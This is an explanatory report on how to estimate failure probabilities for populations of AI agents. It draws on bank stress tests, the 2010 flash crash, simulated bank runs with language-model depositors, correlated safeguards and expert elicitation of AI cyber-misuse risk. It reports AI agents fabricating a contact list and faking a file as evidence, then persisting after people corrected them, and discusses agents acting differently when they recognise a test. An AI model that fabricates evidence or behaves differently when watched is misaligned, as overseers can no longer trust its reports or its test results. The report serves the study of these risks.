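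The results were conditional, like the Imperial College projections, and the supervisors had said they were not forecasts. But the test measured capital and did not directly test liquidity, a bank's ability to find cash when it needs it. The European Commission (2010) reported that by November Irish banks were effectively cut off from international market funding. The supervisors had also run the test bank by bank, although Danielsson and Shin had warned that a simulated shock should include everyone else's response to it.

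A stress test can miss large losses if it models interest rates moving in the wrong direction. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession in which short-term rates stayed near zero and the ten-year rate fell below 1%. Instead, inflation rose, and the Federal Reserve raised its policy rate from near zero to more than 4.5% within a year. Silicon Valley Bank, a Californian lender to technology companies, had put much of its depositors' money into long-dated bonds, which lose value when rates rise. A bond portfolio with a duration of six years loses roughly 6% for each percentage point increase.

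On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced a loss of $1.8 billion on bonds it had sold. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. It had grown so fast that it was not due for its first Federal Reserve stress test until 2024. An earlier test would probably not have helped much, because it would have assumed falling interest rates, which would have raised the value of the bank's bonds. The test also measured capital and did not simulate a run. Researchers have since begun to simulate bank runs with AI models as the depositors.

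Banks' own tests were also too mild. Haldane recalled a meeting before the 2007 crisis at which officials asked why banks tested themselves only against very modest shocks. One banker explained that nobody had any incentive to show management a severe test, because in a severe shock they would lose their bonuses and perhaps their jobs, and the authorities would have to rescue the bank anyway.

Two prominent failures aren't enough to estimate how often stress tests fail. Most banks that pass never face the shock in the scenario, so their survival is little evidence of the test's accuracy either. The tests are most informative when a bank fails one, because the bank then knows of a specific shock it could not withstand and can raise capital before such a shock occurs.

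### Fourteen seconds in May

The flash crash of 6 May 2010 is the best-documented case of harm from interacting algorithms. The two US market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, spent almost five months reconstructing it from trading records.

They traced the acceleration to one investor's program for selling 75,000 stock index futures, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders, whose algorithms buy and sell within fractions of a second, first bought the contracts and then began trading them rapidly with one another. This extra volume made the program sell faster, although hardly anyone new was buying. In one stretch of 14 seconds, the high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they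 sold.

The exchange's automatic safeguard then paused trading in the futures for five seconds, and their price began to recover. Many individual shares kept falling for a few more minutes, and some sold for a penny.

The selling program worked as its users had set it up. Volume is usually a reasonable sign of how much a market can absorb, but it stopped being one when other algorithms produced the volume. Critics have disputed how much weight the regulators gave to this one program, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader who had placed large orders he meant to cancel. So even with nearly complete records, investigators could establish the feedback more firmly than the cause. A single crash is also very little evidence of how often to expect another. The crash was more useful for finding a remedy, since a short pause gave human traders and other buyers time to return.

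### What officials can say about AI

Central banks now expect AI to bring back several of these problems. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned in April 2025 that firms relying on similar models could take similar positions and react in the same way under stress, amplifying a shock. It also said that trading models could learn that crises are profitable and act to make them more likely, but it did not estimate the probability of either risk.

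The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, reported in October 2025 that most authorities were still at an early stage of monitoring AI in finance and lacked comparable data. In January 2026 a committee of the UK Parliament urged the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority to run AI-specific stress tests. Such tests could show which firms depend on the same model, but their designers would have to choose the right failure to test, which was also the difficulty with Ireland and Silicon Valley Bank.

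Two Federal Reserve economists, writing in a personal capacity, have made the most detailed attempt to express these worries mathematically. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) start from the formula banks use to calculate the expected loss on a loan, which multiplies the probability of default by the share of the loan the bank would lose and the amount it has lent. For an AI agent, they multiply the probability of a harmful action by its severity and its "blast radius", or how far the harm reaches.

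They then consider a fleet of agents that all run on one model. A fault in the model affects every agent at once, so the average loss in the worst cases has a floor that adding agents cannot lower. The variance of correlated errors has a similar floor. Splitting the fleet into separate groups can stop a problem from spreading between agents, but it does not remove a fault that they all share from the start.

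Nagaraj and Lee conclude that neither monitoring nor intervention after deployment can remove the risk of irreversible harm, so regulators should limit dependence on any single model beforehand. Their argument that some risk will remain is strong. Their further claim that monitoring cannot help depends partly on the assumption that no reviewer can intercept an irreversible action before it takes effect. That assumption would not hold for a bank that waits an hour before releasing large payments.

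Their numbers are also illustrative, and they describe fitting the model to real deployments as the central open problem. To solve it, supervisors would need to know which firms' agents run on which models and how those agents behaved on the same bad day. The Financial Stability Board found that most authorities are only beginning to collect even the first kind of information.

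## Can simulated AI agents yield a probability of failure?

Supervisors who have no records of how AI agents behave when things go wrong can try to generate them by running the agents in a simulation. They have one advantage over epidemiologists, because the simulation can use the same models that a company is about to deploy, with the same instructions and tools, whereas the people in an individual-based epidemic model follow the modeller's assumptions about how people mix. A tester can also copy an agent, reset it and run the same simulated day a thousand times, which is impossible with people or animals.

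Although the agents in the simulation are real, a modeller still designs the market, the customers and the adverse conditions, and the simulated failure rate depends on all of them.

### What testers have to build

*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a report from Australia's Gradient Institute, calls simulation the "workhorse" of testing before deployment. Its main reason is that an agent's behaviour depends on its history. After several rounds of messages from other agents, an agent may act quite differently from how it acted at the start, and testing prompts one at a time can't cover all the possible histories.

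They divide a simulation into four parts. For the thousand purchasing agents, the environment would be the suppliers and their prices, which respond to what the agents buy. The agents would be the company's actual models, with their prompts, memory and software tools. The infrastructure would be the messaging system and databases the agents share, and the controls would include spending limits and alarms. Testers can then change one part at a time, for example by adding agents until the group's behaviour changes abruptly, cutting a communication link or introducing a malfunctioning agent.

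Reid and colleagues recommend testing in four stages, each of which exposes the company to more possible harm:

- Simplified simulations, which give early clues about how the agents interact.
- Sandboxed tests, which have realistic constraints but no connection to the outside world.
- A pilot, which is a small real deployment with extra safeguards and supervision.
- Full deployment, with monitoring for both known and unknown failures.

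Each stage is a check on the one before, and a discrepancy is a reason to stop and investigate. A pilot can also mislead, because the extra supervision may hide coordination problems that appear once it is reduced.

The main doubt about the early stages is their external validity, or how well results from a test or simulation hold in the real setting. Testers often give agents fewer tools, tidier information and less time than they will have in use. More realism helps only up to a point, because a more detailed simulation looks more like a real company in general but is harder to fit to one particular company.

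A short test can miss failures like one in the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several developers share a digital workspace. OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people and asked a Claude model to look it up. The Claude model created an empty file with a matching name, and the other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents spent four days searching for the list, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. The error needed shared files, lasting memory and several days to develop, and a brief simulation may include none of these.

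### Fifteen depositors and a fragile bank

In September 2026, Fu, Xu and Ren tested seven current language models in three small simulated financial worlds and counted the failures (*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, 2026). In their test system, FRAIL, the language models make the decisions, while software keeps the accounts and enforces the rules.

In the first world, 15 depositors decide in each of 12 rounds whether to leave their money in a bank. The bank has 1.125 in cash and 15.075 in long-term assets, against deposits of 15. Each unit of assets pays 1.131 if held to the end, but only 0.85 if sold early. The bank owes depositors who stay 1.114 per unit deposited. Once its cash is gone, the bank has to meet each withdrawal of 1 by selling assets that would have paid 1.131/0.85, or 1.33, at the end. The withdrawal cancels a debt of only 1.114, so the bank loses about 0.22.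 It becomes insolvent when total withdrawals pass 8.48, or 57% of deposits.

The depositors cannot communicate. Each sees its own balance and the bank's position at the end of the previous round, then gives a probability of withdrawing. The software uses that probability to decide at random whether the depositor withdraws.

The second world has a borrower with almost no cash and eight lenders. Two loans fall due in each of rounds 1, 3, 5 and 7. Each lender can demand repayment or wait, but the borrower's assets only start to pay out in round 4. In the third, a crowdfunding project needs pledges from 14 of 15 backers within nine rounds. If it falls short, the backers get their money back.

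Fu and colleagues ran five episodes with each model in each world. They then repeated the test with three arrangements that let participants commit to staying. In the first, the bank, borrower or founder pays participants to make a binding promise. In the second, it asks them for unpaid promises, which they can cancel with notice. In the third, participants form their own coalition, and members can see how much the others have committed. The table shows how many of the 35 episodes failed.

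| Arrangement | Bank run | Debt rollover | Crowdfunding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | 29 | 8 |
| Paid promises | 16 | 17 | 1 |
| Unpaid promises | 10 | 13 | 5 |
| Coalition | 9 | 15 | 5 |

With no arrangement, 77% of bank runs and 83% of debt rollovers ended in failure. Nobody had told any agent to cause trouble, and both the bank and the borrower would have survived if everyone had waited. Of the 29 failed debt rollovers, 26 collapsed before the borrower's first assets paid out. Depositor coalitions cut bank failures to 26%.

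Paying for promises worked less well in the bank and debt worlds, partly because the payments added to what the bank or borrower owed. When participants had committed more than 45% of the funds within three rounds, 82% of episodes succeeded, compared with 37% when they had committed 10% or less. This comparison mixes different models and arrangements, so it does not prove that early commitment caused the success.

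### Why 77% is not the chance of a bank run

Fu and colleagues deliberately chose numbers that put the bank near its tipping point. A depositor who withdraws gets 1, while one who stays gets 1.114 if the bank survives and about 0.84 if it fails just past the threshold. If we ignore the option of withdrawing later, staying has the higher expected payoff only when the bank's chance of survival is above about 59%, so a modest change in depositors' expectations can decide whether the bank fails.

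The bank's proportions also match those that *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) derived from Silicon Valley Bank's balance sheet. So 77% is at best a failure rate for banks in the same position as one that failed. A probability for banks in general would depend on how many banks are in that position, which the simulation cannot show. Deposit insurance removes most people's reason to run, and the simulation does not include it. Fu and colleagues write that their results are not forecasts of real crises.

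Banks still failed in 17 of 20 episodes under easier conditions, with more cash and better returns, so the fragility doesn't depend on one exact setting. But this check used only four of the seven models, and it left out DeepSeek and MiniMax, which had accounted for seven of the eight banks that survived the main test.

The outcome depended heavily on the model, which was the same for every agent in an episode. The bank survived all five episodes with DeepSeek's model, two with MiniMax's and one with Qwen's, and it failed every time with the other four (two GPT models, a Claude model and a GLM model). Even five survivals out of five are weak evidence about one model, and DeepSeek's ran below its default reasoning setting because its reasoning kept exceeding the limit at the default. The same model lost all five debt rollovers, so a tester who had seen only the bank results would have badly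 misjudged it.

Real depositors would probably use a mixture of models, and averaging the failure rates of single-model banks doesn't give the failure rate of a mixed bank. Suppose depositors using one model always withdraw and those using another never do. The two single-model banks would fail 100% and 0% of the time, an average of 50%. But an evenly mixed bank would always survive, because it would lose half its deposits and can withstand losing 57%. If 60% of its depositors used the first model, it would always fail. Real agents would also react to the withdrawals they saw, which makes a mixed bank's failure rate even harder to predict.

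The clustering by model also makes the estimate less certain. If the 35 episodes were independent, the 95% interval around 77% would run from 61% to 88%. But results differ much more between models than within them, so the 35 episodes provide about as much information as nine independent ones. Treating the seven models as the sample gives an interval from about 43% to 100%. Even that interval assumes the seven are a random sample of the models people will use, which they are not.

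The 26% failure rate with coalitions averages over a similar split, and no single model's rate was close to it. Five of the models survived all 25 episodes they ran between them, while the two GPT models survived only one of their ten.

The comparisons between arrangements are more useful than any of these percentages. Coalitions did best in the bank world under all three sets of financial conditions that Fu and colleagues tried, and unpaid promises did best in the debt world. The ranking was more robust than the numbers, as with plans for endangered species and policies for epidemics. However, five episodes per model are too few to show which arrangement suits which model.

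### When the model stands in for a person

Rajan and Ruaño also simulated bank runs with language models, but their simulated depositors represent people. A small OpenAI model, gpt-4.1-mini, decided whether each depositor would withdraw and what it would post on a simulated social network. The researchers therefore had to show that the model behaves like a human, whereas Fu and colleagues needed only a test setting that resembles the one where the agents will work.

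Rajan and Ruaño checked their model against a laboratory experiment in which people chose between a safer bank and a more fragile one with a higher return, then decided whether to withdraw early. Like the people, the model chose the safer bank more often as the banks became more vulnerable. It withdrew early mainly when vulnerability was high. But its choices varied less than people's, and they matched people's choices less closely when the model was given worked examples.

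This is more behavioural evidence than most simulations of this kind offer, but it covers only first-round choices in one experiment. The lack of variation is a problem for estimating risk, because a few unusually nervous depositors may start a run.

They then simulated the crisis of March 2023, with 50 depositors at each of three banks. Across 20 runs with settings drawn partly from Twitter data, Silicon Valley Bank always failed, First Republic failed in 85% of runs and a regional bank never failed. In reality, the first two banks failed and regional banks like the third survived, so the test looks successful.

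Much of that agreement was built in. Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline and set the level of withdrawals that would close it to match what had happened. They based the regional bank on one they chose because Twitter alarm about Silicon Valley Bank had barely spread to it. The outcome for First Republic is more informative, but they scripted some of its path too, and a single crisis can't show whether 85% is right. They describe the study as a proof of concept, not a calibrated forecast.

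They also replaced the language model with a simple formula that combined the bank's condition, social posts and recent withdrawals. The main patterns stayed the same, including a sharp rise in First Republic's failures once enough alarm spread between the banks. This makes the patterns more credible, since they don't depend on one model's quirks, but it also means the language model contributed little to them.

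### An index that predicts simulations

If many clients take advice from AI, a regulator might want a warning sign that it can calculate without simulating everyone. Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, built one for AI wealth advisers. It is meant to predict how far the advisers' own trading could push down the whole market, measured by the five-day fall that they cause or exceed only 1% of the time. Leaving out a scaling constant, the index is

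Yσ√s / (1 − κ)

where Y is how strongly trades move prices, σ is the market's daily volatility and s is the standard deviation of the advisers' combined daily trading. The feedback term κ works like k in the spiral of forced selling: it is larger when falling prices cause more selling and that selling lowers prices further.

Kohli simulated five years in each of 240 economies with randomly chosen features, such as the advisers' share of the market and the number of companies providing their models. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each run and used it to predict the worst losses in the second half, fitting the relationship on 160 economies and testing it on the other 80.

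In the test economies, the index accounted for 56% of the variation in losses on a logarithmic scale (R² = 0.56). An R² of 0 means that a measure predicts no better than guessing the average. The advisers' share of the market scored 0.23, and provider concentration, the measure that worries many regulators, scored −0.01. The index did equally well in these economies without its feedback term.

This is a prediction about simulations. The 80 test economies had new settings but ran on the same software and rules. The simulator moves prices according to the square root of the advisers' unabsorbed trading, and the index contains a similar square root. Some of the index's success must come from this shared assumption, and it could do much worse in a market where prices respond differently. Kohli acknowledges that data on real trading by such agents do not yet exist at scale.

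The simulated advisers are also programs with fixed rules, not language models. Kohli took the correlations between their views from measurements by Ross and colleagues. Using fixed rules loses the main advantage of simulating AI agents, but it makes it possible to run hundreds of economies with little computing power.

Provider concentration can still be harmful despite the score of −0.01. Kohli also made one provider's advisers falsely pessimistic for five days. The market fell by about 1.05% when that provider served 80% of clients, compared with 0.19% when it was one of ten equal providers. Concentration had little effect on ordinary market-wide selling because the advisers' opinions mostly moved money from one share to another. The large sales came from risk rules that required everyone to cut their holdings at the same time. Varying those rules, spreading sales over five days and capping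 trading under stress cut the worst losses by 63%, while using more providers made no measurable difference.

Nagaraj and Lee argued that regulators should limit dependence on any single model. If Kohli's simulated market is roughly right, such limits would help against a faulty provider but do little about simultaneous selling.

### No failures in 300 runs

The failures that matter most are often too rare to appear in a few dozen runs. Runs without a failure still put an upper bound on the failure rate, as they do for reactors that have operated without an accident. If a company simulates its thousand purchasing agents for 300 independent days without a collapse, it can be 95% confident that the chance of collapse is below about 1% per day. For N runs without a collapse, the bound is the value of p at which (1 − p)ᴺ equals 5%.

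Reid and colleagues suggest allowing for the gap between simulation and reality by multiplying the failure rate in simulation, p, by a safety factor, n, to estimate the rate in deployment. n should be small for a well-validated simulation of a constrained setting and larger for a complex one. If a company observes no failures in simulation, this estimate is zero whatever the value of n, so the company has to multiply the upper bound on the failure rate instead. The table shows this calculation with an illustrative factor of 10.

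| Independent runs without a failure | 95% upper bound | Upper bound times 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 45% | over 100% |
| 35 | 8.2% | 82% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 10% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% | 1.0% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.10% |

Simulating days is much easier than waiting for a log of real ones to fill up, but it still takes computation. A single FRAIL bank run with no arrangement can take 180 calls to a language model (15 depositors over 12 rounds), so 30,000 of them could take 5.4 million calls.

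The safety factor has other problems. Engineers can base a bridge's safety factor on long experience of how similar structures fail, but nobody has a comparable record for populations of AI agents, so choosing 10 over 3 or 100 is mostly a guess. Multiplying a high failure rate can also give a probability above 100%, as when doubling FRAIL's 77% gives 154%. A factor above 1 makes sense only if the simulation understates the real risk, but FRAIL probably overstates it for an ordinary bank, because its designers put the bank near its tipping point.

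Reid and colleagues recommend looking for rare failures by causing trouble on purpose instead of repeating normal days. This can yield a probability if testers also know how often the trouble occurs. Suppose the purchasing agents collapse in 30% of simulated days when a supplier's price feed is wrong, and the feed is wrong on one day in a thousand. The chance of a collapse from this cause is 0.3 × 0.001, or 3 in 10,000 per day. A hundred runs with a faulty feed are enough to estimate the 30% roughly. If the company simulated ordinary days, when the feed is rarely wrong, it would expect to need more than 3,000 runs to see one such collapse.

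The one-in-a-thousand figure must come from outside the simulation, such as from the supplier's records. The sum also leaves out any kind of trouble that testers didn't think of, the same gap that Kaplan and Garrick tried to fill with their category "other".

### A different prompt, a different agent

More simulation runs narrow the uncertainty about one exact set-up. But Reid and colleagues warn that changing a prompt's wording or adding a tool can change the group's behaviour so much that the result is effectively a different agent. They advise rewording the prompts without changing their meaning, to see whether the results hold.

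FRAIL's bank prompt includes a reminder to each depositor that heavy withdrawals in previous rounds "may indicate elevated risk". An equally accurate reminder that the bank can pay everyone if they all wait might have produced fewer runs. Fu and colleagues varied the financial conditions in their robustness checks but not this wording, so it is unclear how much of the 77% depends on it.

A better design would treat wording as another source of variation, as with the seven models. Three hundred runs spread over 30 versions of the prompt would be better evidence about deployment than 300 runs of one version, because the company will probably edit its prompts after the test. The runs would no longer be independent, though. If one wording in 30 causes collapses, ten extra runs of each of the other 29 won't reveal it.

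An agent might also behave differently because it recognises a test. In FRAIL, the bank prompt begins by telling the model that it is "simulating the behavior of a single depositor". A model may respond by acting like a frightened person, but handle a client's real savings more calmly. It could also be more careful in a test than in real use. More runs don't help with either problem, because every run has the same bias.

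*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a second Gradient Institute report, describes a partial check called a honeypot evaluation. Testers keep the task the same but tell some agents that they are being evaluated, others that the work is live, and others that nobody is monitoring them. If failure rates differ between the groups, the test result can't be carried over to deployment. Similar rates are mildly reassuring, but an agent may not believe the prompt. Comparing a sandbox with a pilot is a stronger check because the pilot really is live.

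### Systems that can only be run

Some people object that the only way to find out what certain systems will do is to run them. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued in the 1980s that, for many systems, no calculation can reach the outcome faster than following every step. He called this computational irreducibility. His main examples are cellular automata, which are rows or grids of coloured cells. A fixed rule sets each cell's next colour based on its current colour and those of its neighbours. Even very simple rules can produce patterns that look random.

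Populations of language-model agents may well be irreducible in this sense, because it seems unlikely that anyone could derive the FRAIL results from the models' parameters without running the models. If so, that is a strong argument for simulation.

It is a weaker argument against estimating risk. A tester can estimate a failure rate by running the system many times and counting the failures, without predicting any single run. Some questions may also have shortcuts even when others don't. The physicists Navot Israeli and Nigel Goldenfeld showed in 2004 that some automata that look irreducible cell by cell become predictable when only large blocks of cells are tracked. Similarly, one can calculate that the bank becomes insolvent when withdrawals pass 57% of deposits, even though nobody could predict which FRAIL depositor would withdraw in round 3.

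Irreducibility matters more when the system changes. An engineer with a formula for a bridge can calculate the effect of a new load, while a tester without a formula has to repeat every test after each model update. Irreducibility also matters when part of the system can't be copied. A company can rerun its own agents, but not its customers or its competitors' agents.

### Who can run the whole system?

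The Gradient Institute's August 2026 report sorts agent systems by who governs them. Under singular governance, one organisation controls every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations put agents into a shared environment with agreed rules. In open environments no one is in charge, and agents may meet counterparties that nobody can identify. The government's official summary, *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), warns of failures between agents that "no single organisation's controls can reach", and often no single organisation can simulate those failures either.

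A company that governs every agent can simulate the real group, and the institute's 2025 report covers only this case. But companies can easily misjudge whether they govern every agent. If a customer starts using a personal AI agent to deal with a company's service agent, the system contains an agent that the company has never tested, and a simulation with human customers would not include it.

For federated systems, Reid and colleagues suggest that participants test their agents together in a simulated environment, as one way to reveal collective failures such as using up a shared resource. This could work well, but each firm would have to supply its actual agent, including instructions that may reveal its negotiating strategy. The shared rules would probably have to make testing compulsory, because firms that benefit from a failure have little reason to help find it. For example, sellers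 gain at their customers' expense when pricing agents learn to keep prices high.

In an open environment, a tester doesn't know how many parties there are. One agent can pose as many, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. Any simulation must therefore assume a mix of agents, and FRAIL's results suggest that the assumed mix could determine the estimated failure rate. A tester can justify only conditional results, such as one failure rate if most counterparties use the same model and another if they are hostile.

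Reid and colleagues interviewed people in industry in mid-2026 and found that few organisations were deliberately connecting agents across business functions. This limits the present danger, but it leaves very little real experience to check simulations against.

Kohli proposes a way to collect some of that experience without exposing anyone's trades. Each platform would add up its clients' trades, and an encrypted procedure would combine the totals, so a regulator would see only the market-wide sum plus a little random noise. In simulated tests with 100,000 clients, the noise typically changed the estimated number of independent decision-makers by 0.2%, even at the strictest privacy setting. A regulator could then compare a simulation's predictions with what the agents did, though only on platforms that took part.

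## What can scenario analysis estimate, and what does it leave out?

Scenario analysis works out the consequences of specified chains of events. It is partly a disciplined way to think of problems that testers can then cause on purpose in a simulation. Analysts also use scenarios to produce numbers, by estimating how likely each step in a chain is and combining the estimates. Touzet and colleagues argue that risk modelling needs both scenarios and estimates, because estimates alone give an incomplete picture and analysts can't weigh trade-offs using only scenarios. The second claim is too strong, because a scenario that reveals a cheap fix is useful even if nobody knows how likely the accident was.

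### Finding trouble without a broken part

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, use scenarios to discover risks. One scenario covers a smart grid, an electricity network in which software helps to balance supply and demand, and another covers social welfare. In the grid scenario, they identify four patterns: trading agents herd and make prices volatile, agents collude without an explicit agreement, prices become chaotic when different kinds of agents react to one another, and agents develop their own ways of communicating. In the welfare scenario, they identify implicit social scoring.

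Herding can cause problems without any malfunction. If ten thousand home batteries are all set to charge during the cheapest hour of the night, they push up the price and may overload the local cables. Darius and colleagues argue that risks depend on the domain, so a list drawn up for electricity may not fit hospitals. They aim to identify and classify risks, and their result, like Hammond and colleagues' catalogue, is a list of hazards without probabilities.

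System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), developed by the MIT engineer Nancy Leveson, is a more systematic way to search. Leveson argues that many accidents come from inadequate control rather than broken parts. For example, the sensors and software on NASA's Mars Polar Lander both worked as specified, but NASA probably lost the lander in 1999 because the software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for touchdown and shut off the engines about 40 metres above the ground.

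An analyst using STPA first names the losses to prevent, then draws a diagram of who controls what, with which commands and what feedback. For each command, the analyst asks when it would be dangerous:

- if the controller doesn't give it
- if the controller gives it in the wrong circumstances
- if it comes too early, too late or out of order
- if it stops too soon or goes on too long

The last step is to work out why a controller might do any of these things.

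In the example of the thousand purchasing agents, the command "place an order" is dangerous when hundreds of other agents are placing the same order, because together they bid up the price. An agent could easily do this, since in the diagram it gets no feedback about what the others are ordering. The analyst has found the problem without assuming that any agent makes a mistake, and can use the diagram to find a remedy, such as a shared limit on total orders. STPA doesn't estimate how often the problem will occur. It also works best when someone can draw the whole diagram, which is rarely possible when agents from unknown owners meet in an open environment.

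### Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten

To estimate a probability, an analyst has to assign numbers to a chain of events. Suppose the purchasing agents' price feed has an error on one day in a thousand, and three safeguards could stop the error from causing a ruinous order. One checks the feed, one reviews each order and one approves the day's total. When tested alone, each misses one error in ten.

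An event tree starts from an initiating event, here the faulty feed, and branches at each safeguard according to whether it works. Multiplying the probabilities along the worst path gives 1/1,000 × 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10, or one ruinous order in a million days, which is about 2,700 years. (A fault tree runs the other way, from the ruinous order back to the combinations of failures that could cause it.)

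That multiplication is correct only if the second safeguard misses one in ten of the errors that the first missed, and the third misses one in ten of the errors that both missed. As with correlated agents, testing each safeguard separately can't show whether this is true.

A Bayesian network can represent the difference. It is a diagram of uncertain events, with arrows from causes to effects, in which the probability of each event depends only on the events that point to it. Suppose a tenth of feed errors are subtle. Each safeguard misses 55% of subtle errors and 5% of obvious ones, so it still misses 10% overall. If the safeguards are independent once we know which kind of error it is, the chance that all three miss is

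0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ = 1.7%

That is about 1 in 60, not 1 in 1,000. The network can also update on evidence. Once two safeguards have missed an error, the error is probably subtle, and the third safeguard has a 52% chance of missing it.

But the company may not know how many errors are subtle. If it knows only the three failure rates, very little follows. Picture 100 errors, of which each safeguard misses ten. They could all miss the same ten, or each could miss a different ten, in which case no error gets past all three. In general,

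max(0, p₁ + p₂ + p₃ − 2) ≤ P(all three fail) ≤ min(p₁, p₂, p₃)

so the answer lies anywhere from 0 to 1 in 10. Adding safeguards doesn't necessarily help. With ten of them, independence would give 1 in 10 billion, but the upper limit would still be 1 in 10. Testing safeguards together is more useful. If two of them both miss only two errors in 100, all three can't miss more than two.

Nuclear engineers have the same problem with backup pumps and diesel generators, and they use failure records to narrow the range. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps a database of cases in which one cause, such as a repeated maintenance mistake, disabled several similar components. Analysts count the events in which one, two or more components in a group failed, and use these counts to estimate figures such as the beta factor (β), the share of a component's failures that have a common cause. If each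 safeguard fails with probability p, the chance that all three fail is roughly βp + [(1 − β)p]³.

| Beta factor | Where the figure comes from | All three safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assuming independence | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.005 | Low end for diverse programmable electronics | 1 in 670 |
| 0.05 | High end for diverse programmable electronics | 1 in 170 |
| 0.46 | Upper limit calculated for a panel of AI judges | 1 in 22 |
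| 1 | Assuming every failure is shared | 1 in 10 |

An engineer with good records for diverse electronics can therefore replace "0 to 1 in 10" with "1 in 670 to 1 in 170". Nobody can yet do the same for AI safeguards. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes AI incident reports as too scarce for robust quantitative analysis. Developers also replace models so often that a record of joint failures may be out of date before it is long enough to use. And a beta factor describes accidental failures, so it doesn't account for an attacker who finds one disguise that fools all three safeguards and keeps using it.

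Even the nuclear records have gaps. A count of ordinary generator failures could not have given the probability that a tsunami would leave only one emergency diesel generator working at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, as happened in March 2011.

### What to ask an expert

Where records are missing, analysts turn to structured expert elicitation, a set procedure for getting numerical estimates from specialists. SaferAI, a nonprofit that works on AI risk management, built its methodology around this procedure. The method has six steps: choose scenarios, break each into parts that someone can estimate, estimate the risk without AI, pick test scores that indicate what an AI model can do, ask experts how each part changes with those scores, and combine the answers.

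Experts first answer alone, then discuss their reasons and answer again, and the analysts combine the second answers. For each quantity, the experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range. Answering alone first stops the most confident speaker from setting everyone's estimate, and asking for the extremes is meant to reduce overconfidence.

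Experts look at a task from a benchmark, a standard set of test problems, and imagine a model that can reliably solve that task but none harder. They then estimate the probability that a criminal group using the model would complete a particular step of an attack. Repeating this for about five tasks of increasing difficulty gives a rough curve relating test score to that probability.

### From a test score to $103 million

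In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) applied this method to nine kinds of cyberattack. Their most detailed case is a ransomware attack on a small or medium-sized firm. A group of about ten criminals breaks in through an unpatched application, copies the firm's data, encrypts the originals and demands money.

They started with a world without useful AI. They estimated that 200 of about 700 criminal affiliates were groups of this size, that 40% of those groups attacked firms of this size, that 40% of those attackers both stole and encrypted data, and that 29% of those used this method to break in. That leaves about ten groups. They had three estimates of the number of attacks per group per year (150, 350 and 400) and settled on 200.

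An attack has to succeed at nine uncertain steps. The most likely values run from 50% for getting malicious code to run up to 90% for collecting the data, and their product is 6.4%. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, of which four-fifths is recovery and lost business and one-fifth is ransom. So the yearly harm is

10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

Scaled up to all the affiliates, the ransom part of the estimate comes to about $600 million. One published count of ransom payments worldwide in 2024 was $813 million, which suggests that the ransom estimate has the right order of magnitude. This rough check doesn't test the recovery costs, which make up most of the total.

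The next step was to add AI as it stood in October 2025. The best models then solved 55% of the tasks in Cybench, a set of hacking-competition problems, and 12.5% of those in BountyBench, which uses real software vulnerabilities. The table shows some of the inputs, with the 5th to 95th percentiles in brackets.

| Input | Without AI | With AI as of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 10 (1 to 40) | 12 (4 to 58) |
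| Attempts per group per year | 200 (75 to 500) | 215 (71 to 588) |
| Chance of breaking in | 60% (25% to 90%) | 66% (18% to 93%) |
| Chance of running malicious code | 50% (20% to 90%) | 61% (10% to 92%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.65m ($0.3m to $1.5m) | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) |

A computer then drew a value for every input from these ranges, multiplied the values, and repeated this 100,000 times. The most likely yearly harm came out at $103 million, with a range of $8.8 million to $1.75 billion. For a model able to solve all the benchmark tasks, it was $196 million, with a range of $30 million to $2.9 billion.

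The $103 million figure is the peak of a simulated distribution, while the $102 million figure is a product of best guesses. The two would differ even if AI had changed nothing, so their closeness doesn't show that AI made almost no difference. The most likely chance of a successful attack in the simulation was 1.6%, well below the 6.4% in the calculation without AI, even though the most likely values for the hardest steps had all risen. A low draw at any one of the nine uncertain steps pulls down the whole product.

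The range matters more than the peak because its top is about 200 times its bottom. It covers only uncertainty about the average year, so a single bad year could cost more. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and suggest that comparisons between scenarios are more useful.

Who makes the estimates may matter even more than the range suggests. The figures with AI come from Claude Sonnet 4.5 playing five security experts, because human experts are scarce and slow. Nine of the 43 people the researchers approached also estimated the ransomware scenario. The model's probabilities were within 6% of theirs on average, but its estimates of quantities such as the number of groups were up to 70% lower. When the whole calculation used the human experts' estimates, the resulting increase in harm was sometimes more than ten times as large as with the model's.

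Neither set of estimates can be checked against a record. One human expert's estimate with AI was a third of their estimate without it, perhaps because they overlooked the baseline, and another gave the same answer for every level of AI ability. The language model sometimes predicted less harm from a more capable AI. In two of the nine scenarios, AI as of October 2025 appeared to reduce the risk. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the language model predicting that AI tools would hinder expert attackers, and partly to its ranges being narrower and more symmetrical than the originals, which lowers the average.

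A cybersecurity expert who reviewed the baseline figures did better in a small test. The researchers secretly falsified three of twelve probabilities before sending them to the expert, who objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one person, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

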